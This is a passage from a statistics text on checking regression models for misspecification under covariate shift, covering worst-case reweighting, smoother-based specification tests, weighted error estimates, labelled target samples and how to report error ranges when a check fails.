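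Model averaging can also hint at misspecification. Zhang and colleagues average several fits, from ordinary least squares to full importance weighting, and use the data to set how much each contributes. They prove that if the model is correct and a penalty grows with the sample size, the average settles near ordinary least squares. An average that relies heavily on the weighted fits therefore suggests misspecification. An average near ordinary least squares is less informative, because the penalty pulls it in that direction and the weighted fits may have been too noisy to contribute much.

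### Searching for the most damaging shift

Wen and colleagues ask whether any plausible shift could make a different model preferable. The analyst specifies a set of possible reweightings of the training data, then fits one model the ordinary way and another to minimize the worst-case error, meaning the largest error under any of these reweightings. If the ordinary fit has a clearly higher worst-case error, no single model in the family is best for every shift in the set.

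This links harmful covariate shift directly to misspecification, although not all misspecification is harmful. If a fitted line stays close to the truth over the relevant range, its misspecification adds little prediction error under any shift within that range. A large error at a single isolated input matters only if the target distribution is concentrated there.

In simulations with 500 cases, the two worst-case errors were nearly equal when the true relationship was linear. When it was cubic, they differed noticeably even for moderately concentrated reweightings. On real data, the difference was statistically significant for linear models of liver disorders and cars' fuel economy, but not after Wen and colleagues switched to more flexible models. Reweighting also reduced the linear models' test error on these two data sets. On the others, it brought no significant improvement and sometimes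 made the error worse. The fuel economy result is the better confirmation because those data contain natural subgroups, whereas Wen and colleagues constructed the shifted test set for liver disorders using weights from their own method.

The result of the comparison depends on which reweightings the analyst allows. Wen and colleagues found that it flagged none of their data sets with a weak set of reweightings and all of them with a strong set. The comparison can also miss misspecification, as in the example of the line through the origin, where one line is best for every symmetric input distribution but has a very different error on each. The worst-case error would reveal the problem, so the analyst should check its size as well as the difference between the two models.

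### Testing the model against a flexible smoother

A check on the training data alone can compare the fitted model with a flexible curve. Shalizi (2024), in *Testing Parametric Regression Specifications with Nonparametric Regression*, gives the following procedure:

1. Fit the parametric model, such as a straight line, and record its mean squared error on the training data.
2. Fit a smoother, which estimates the curve without assuming its form, and record its error.
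3. Subtract the smoother's error from the model's error.
4. Simulate new outcomes from the parametric model at the same inputs, refit both and record the difference again.
5. Repeat step 4 many times. The p-value is approximately the share of simulated differences at least as large as the real one.

The simulation is necessary because a smoother can fit noise and so have a lower training error than the line even when the line is correct. ErrX also generates outcomes from the fitted model, which hides an omitted curve. Here that does no harm, because the simulated outcomes serve only to show what difference in training error to expect if the model were correct.

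Shalizi tests a linear model on 300 cases with inputs between 0 and 3, where the truth is log(1 + x) and the noise has standard deviation 0.15. The line explains 81% of the variance and looks adequate, but its mean squared error is 0.0311, compared with 0.0240 for a smoother. None of 200 simulations from the fitted line produced such a large difference, so the p-value is about 0.005. When the truth is a line, the p-value is 0.14.

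The rejection is a useful warning, but it does not show how large the error will be elsewhere. For inputs spread evenly between 3 and 6, the fitted line's mean squared error would be about 0.24, more than seven times the training error. The test also cannot detect curvature that begins above 3, where there are no data.

A high p-value may also mean only that the sample is too small. This is more likely with many inputs, because the smoother needs much of the data just to find the function's general shape. Shalizi suggests comparing the model with an additive one, which has a separate curve for each input. This comparison restores some power but would miss an omitted product of two inputs.

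The procedure averages over the training inputs, so a large error where those inputs are sparse adds little to the average. Hou and Xia (2026), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, measure the discrepancy over the target inputs instead. They fit a flexible curve using capped importance weights, then use a bootstrap to find a radius c such that, with a chosen probability, the true function lies within a root-mean-square distance c of the curve over the target inputs. They reject a candidate function if its distance from the curve exceeds c.

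This result can also give a range for the target error. If the true function is within c of the curve, the candidate's root-mean-square distance from the truth is between d − c and d + c. For example, if d = 2 and c = 0.5, the mean squared omitted structure is between 2.25 and 6.25. The range is based on distances between functions, not coefficients, so it does not have the blind spot described above. But it requires overlap, a fairly smooth true function and well-behaved weights. Hou and Xia's main theorems also assume the weights are known.

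### Holding out the cases most like the target

An analyst can also simulate the shift within the training data. The analyst ranks the training cases by their estimated importance weights, fits the model to the cases least like the target, and tests it on those most like the target.

In the quadratic example with target N(2, 1), the weights increase with x, so the analyst would fit a line to the inputs below zero and test it on those above. In large samples that line is close to −0.38 − 0.10x, and its error on the held-out half is about 5.9, compared with about 1.5 under random hold-out. If the true function were a straight line, the same test with 100 cases would give an error of about 1.2, all of it from noise and parameter uncertainty, so an error of 5.9 clearly suggests that the fitted line is missing a curve.

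The 5.9 does not estimate the target error. The ranking would be the same for N(1, 1), where the fitted line's error is 2.75, and for N(2, 1), where it is 9.5. The line in the rehearsal is also fitted to only half the data, and how far it must extrapolate depends on where the analyst divides the cases.

Xu and Tibshirani ran a similar rehearsal with their clustered split of the crime data, but they separated the states as widely as possible without aiming at a particular target. Background knowledge can also suggest a split. Wen and colleagues used cancer records to train mostly on stage 4 patients and test mostly on earlier-stage patients.

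A poor result can have other causes, such as an unrecorded variable that differs between the two groups. If the model does well, that shows only that it extrapolates well from one part of the training data to another. When even the most target-like training cases are far from typical target cases, the relationship may start to curve beyond them.

### When the error estimates disagree

Cross-validation, ErrX and importance-weighted cross-validation make different assumptions, so their differences carry some information about what is wrong.

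| Pattern | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| ErrX is above cross-validation | The coefficients are uncertain at the target inputs, and more training data would help |
| The weighted estimate is well above both | The model omits structure that matters on the target, the noise is larger there, or a few heavy weights dominate |
| The weighted estimate is well below both | The model fits well where the target inputs lie, or the sample lacks the training cases that matter most |

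The gap between cross-validation and ErrX is almost useless for detecting an omitted curve, because the two estimates have the same large-sample limit. The weighted estimate can reveal a curve, and the analyst can distinguish the curve from larger noise by averaging the signed held-out residuals with the same weights. Noise averages zero at every input, but the omitted curve in the quadratic example would make the weighted average about 0.5 when the target is N(1, 1). A clearly nonzero average therefore suggests omitted structure, although an average of zero doesn't rule it out.

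With 100 training cases, the gap between error estimates is often too noisy to interpret. For the target N(1, 1), the weighted estimate is expected to be 1.2 above the cross-validation estimate, but its standard deviation is 3.3. The difference in slopes is a more sensitive check because it is 1.6 times its standard error.

The effective sample size is also only a rough guide to this noise. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) compares three shifts with the same effective sample size. The variance of one weighted estimate is more than twice as large when the heavy weights fall on cases with large errors as when they fall on cases with small ones.

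Agreement between the estimates is only weak evidence that they are accurate. For the target N(2, 1), all three are typically below 2 when the sample has no input above 2.5, although the true error is 9.5. They also agreed in the earlier example of an unrecorded variable, where all three were too low.

### A small labelled target sample

If the analyst can obtain outcomes for a random sample of target cases, the average loss on that sample estimates the target error directly. Its standard error is

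$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_L}{\sqrt{n_L}},$$

where $n_L$ is the number of labelled target cases and $s_L$ is the standard deviation of their losses. This holds for any model, with or without overlap, and even if the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed. For a misclassification rate e, $s_L$ is about $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$. If the rate is about 20%, a standard error of 2.5 percentage points requires 0.2 × 0.8/0.025² = 256 labelled cases.

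In the quadratic example with target N(2, 1), the squared errors have a standard deviation of 17.4. About 340 labelled target cases would reduce the standard error to 10% of the true error. As shown earlier, the weighted estimate needs about 820,000 training cases for the same precision.

Detecting a failure requires far fewer cases than measuring the error. If the fitted model and its estimated noise variance of 1.5 were right, about 5% of target outcomes would fall more than two standard deviations (2.45) from the fitted line, but about 36% do. An analyst who labels ten target cases and flags the model if three or more fall that far from the line would flag it about three times in four here, and only about 1% of the time if the model were right.

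A labelled target sample can also help separate misspecification from other problems. Pournaderi works on conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out cases to decide how large a prediction set must be to contain the truth with a chosen probability. One of Pournaderi's tests compares the weighted distribution of held-out errors from the training population with the unweighted distribution of errors on the labelled target cases. The test statistic is based on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the critical value comes from a bootstrap.

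If covariate shift holds and the weights are right, the weighted training errors and the target errors have matching distributions in large samples, even when the model is misspecified. A significant gap between them therefore suggests that the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed or that the weights are wrong. If the target errors match the weighted training errors but not the unweighted ones, the more likely explanation is a misspecified model or noise that varies with the inputs.

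Passing the test proves neither assumption. For example, an analyst who compares absolute errors will miss a shift that changes only the signs of the errors. The test's power depends mainly on the size of the target sample. With 50 labelled target cases and a very precise weighted distribution, the gap must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level.

An average error can hide a group of cases on which the model does badly. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labelled target sample to find such cases. One part of the sample trains an audit model to predict whether the old classifier will be right on a given input. The audit model can use the classifier's confidence and the input's distance from the training data. The other part of the sample sets the size of the prediction sets, so that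 they contain the true label for at least 90% of target cases on average.

The audit model resembles the loss model in a doubly robust estimator, but it learns from target outcomes, so it does not rely on the covariate shift assumption or on extrapolation from the training distribution. It can also be used without knowing why the classifier fails.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 200 to 5,000 labelled cases on simulated data in which 10% of the target cases had become harder to classify. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but fell well short on cases where the old classifier was usually wrong. Retraining the classifier improved coverage on those cases but made the prediction sets unnecessarily large, especially when labels were scarce. The audited methods covered the hard cases much better than the standard method and kept the sets small on average. Results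 were similar for tumour images in which a tenth of the target cases came from a different hospital.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few labels may not be enough to train a good audit model, and that splitting the sample makes this worse. If an analyst splits 200 labelled cases evenly and the shift affects 10% of cases, the audit model has only about ten affected cases to learn from. With a sample this small, the analyst can detect that the average error is too high but may not be able to tell where the errors are.

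### What to report when a check fails

If a check fails, a single error estimate is misleading, so the analyst should report a range instead and state which assumption is in doubt and which inputs it affects.

For the quadratic example with target N(2, 1), suppose the analyst adds x² to the line and estimates its coefficient, c, as 0.5 with a standard error of 0.07, which is typical for 100 training cases. If the true function is quadratic, the original line's target error is about 1 + 34c². For values of c within two standard errors of the estimate, from 0.36 to 0.64, that error is about 5 to 15, compared with the 1.55 given by cross-validation.

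The report should state that the range depends on the assumption that the same quadratic continues where there are few or no training cases. Without overlap, the range comes entirely from such an assumption. If the analyst instead suspects a missing variable, the omitted-variable bound described earlier can provide the range.

The region in doubt is x above 2.5, where training cases are scarce but about 31% of target inputs fall. If the quadratic is right, the line's average error is about 2.6 for x below 2.5 and about 25 for x above 2.5. The analyst could recommend using the line only for x below 2.5 and collecting outcomes for x above 2.5 first.
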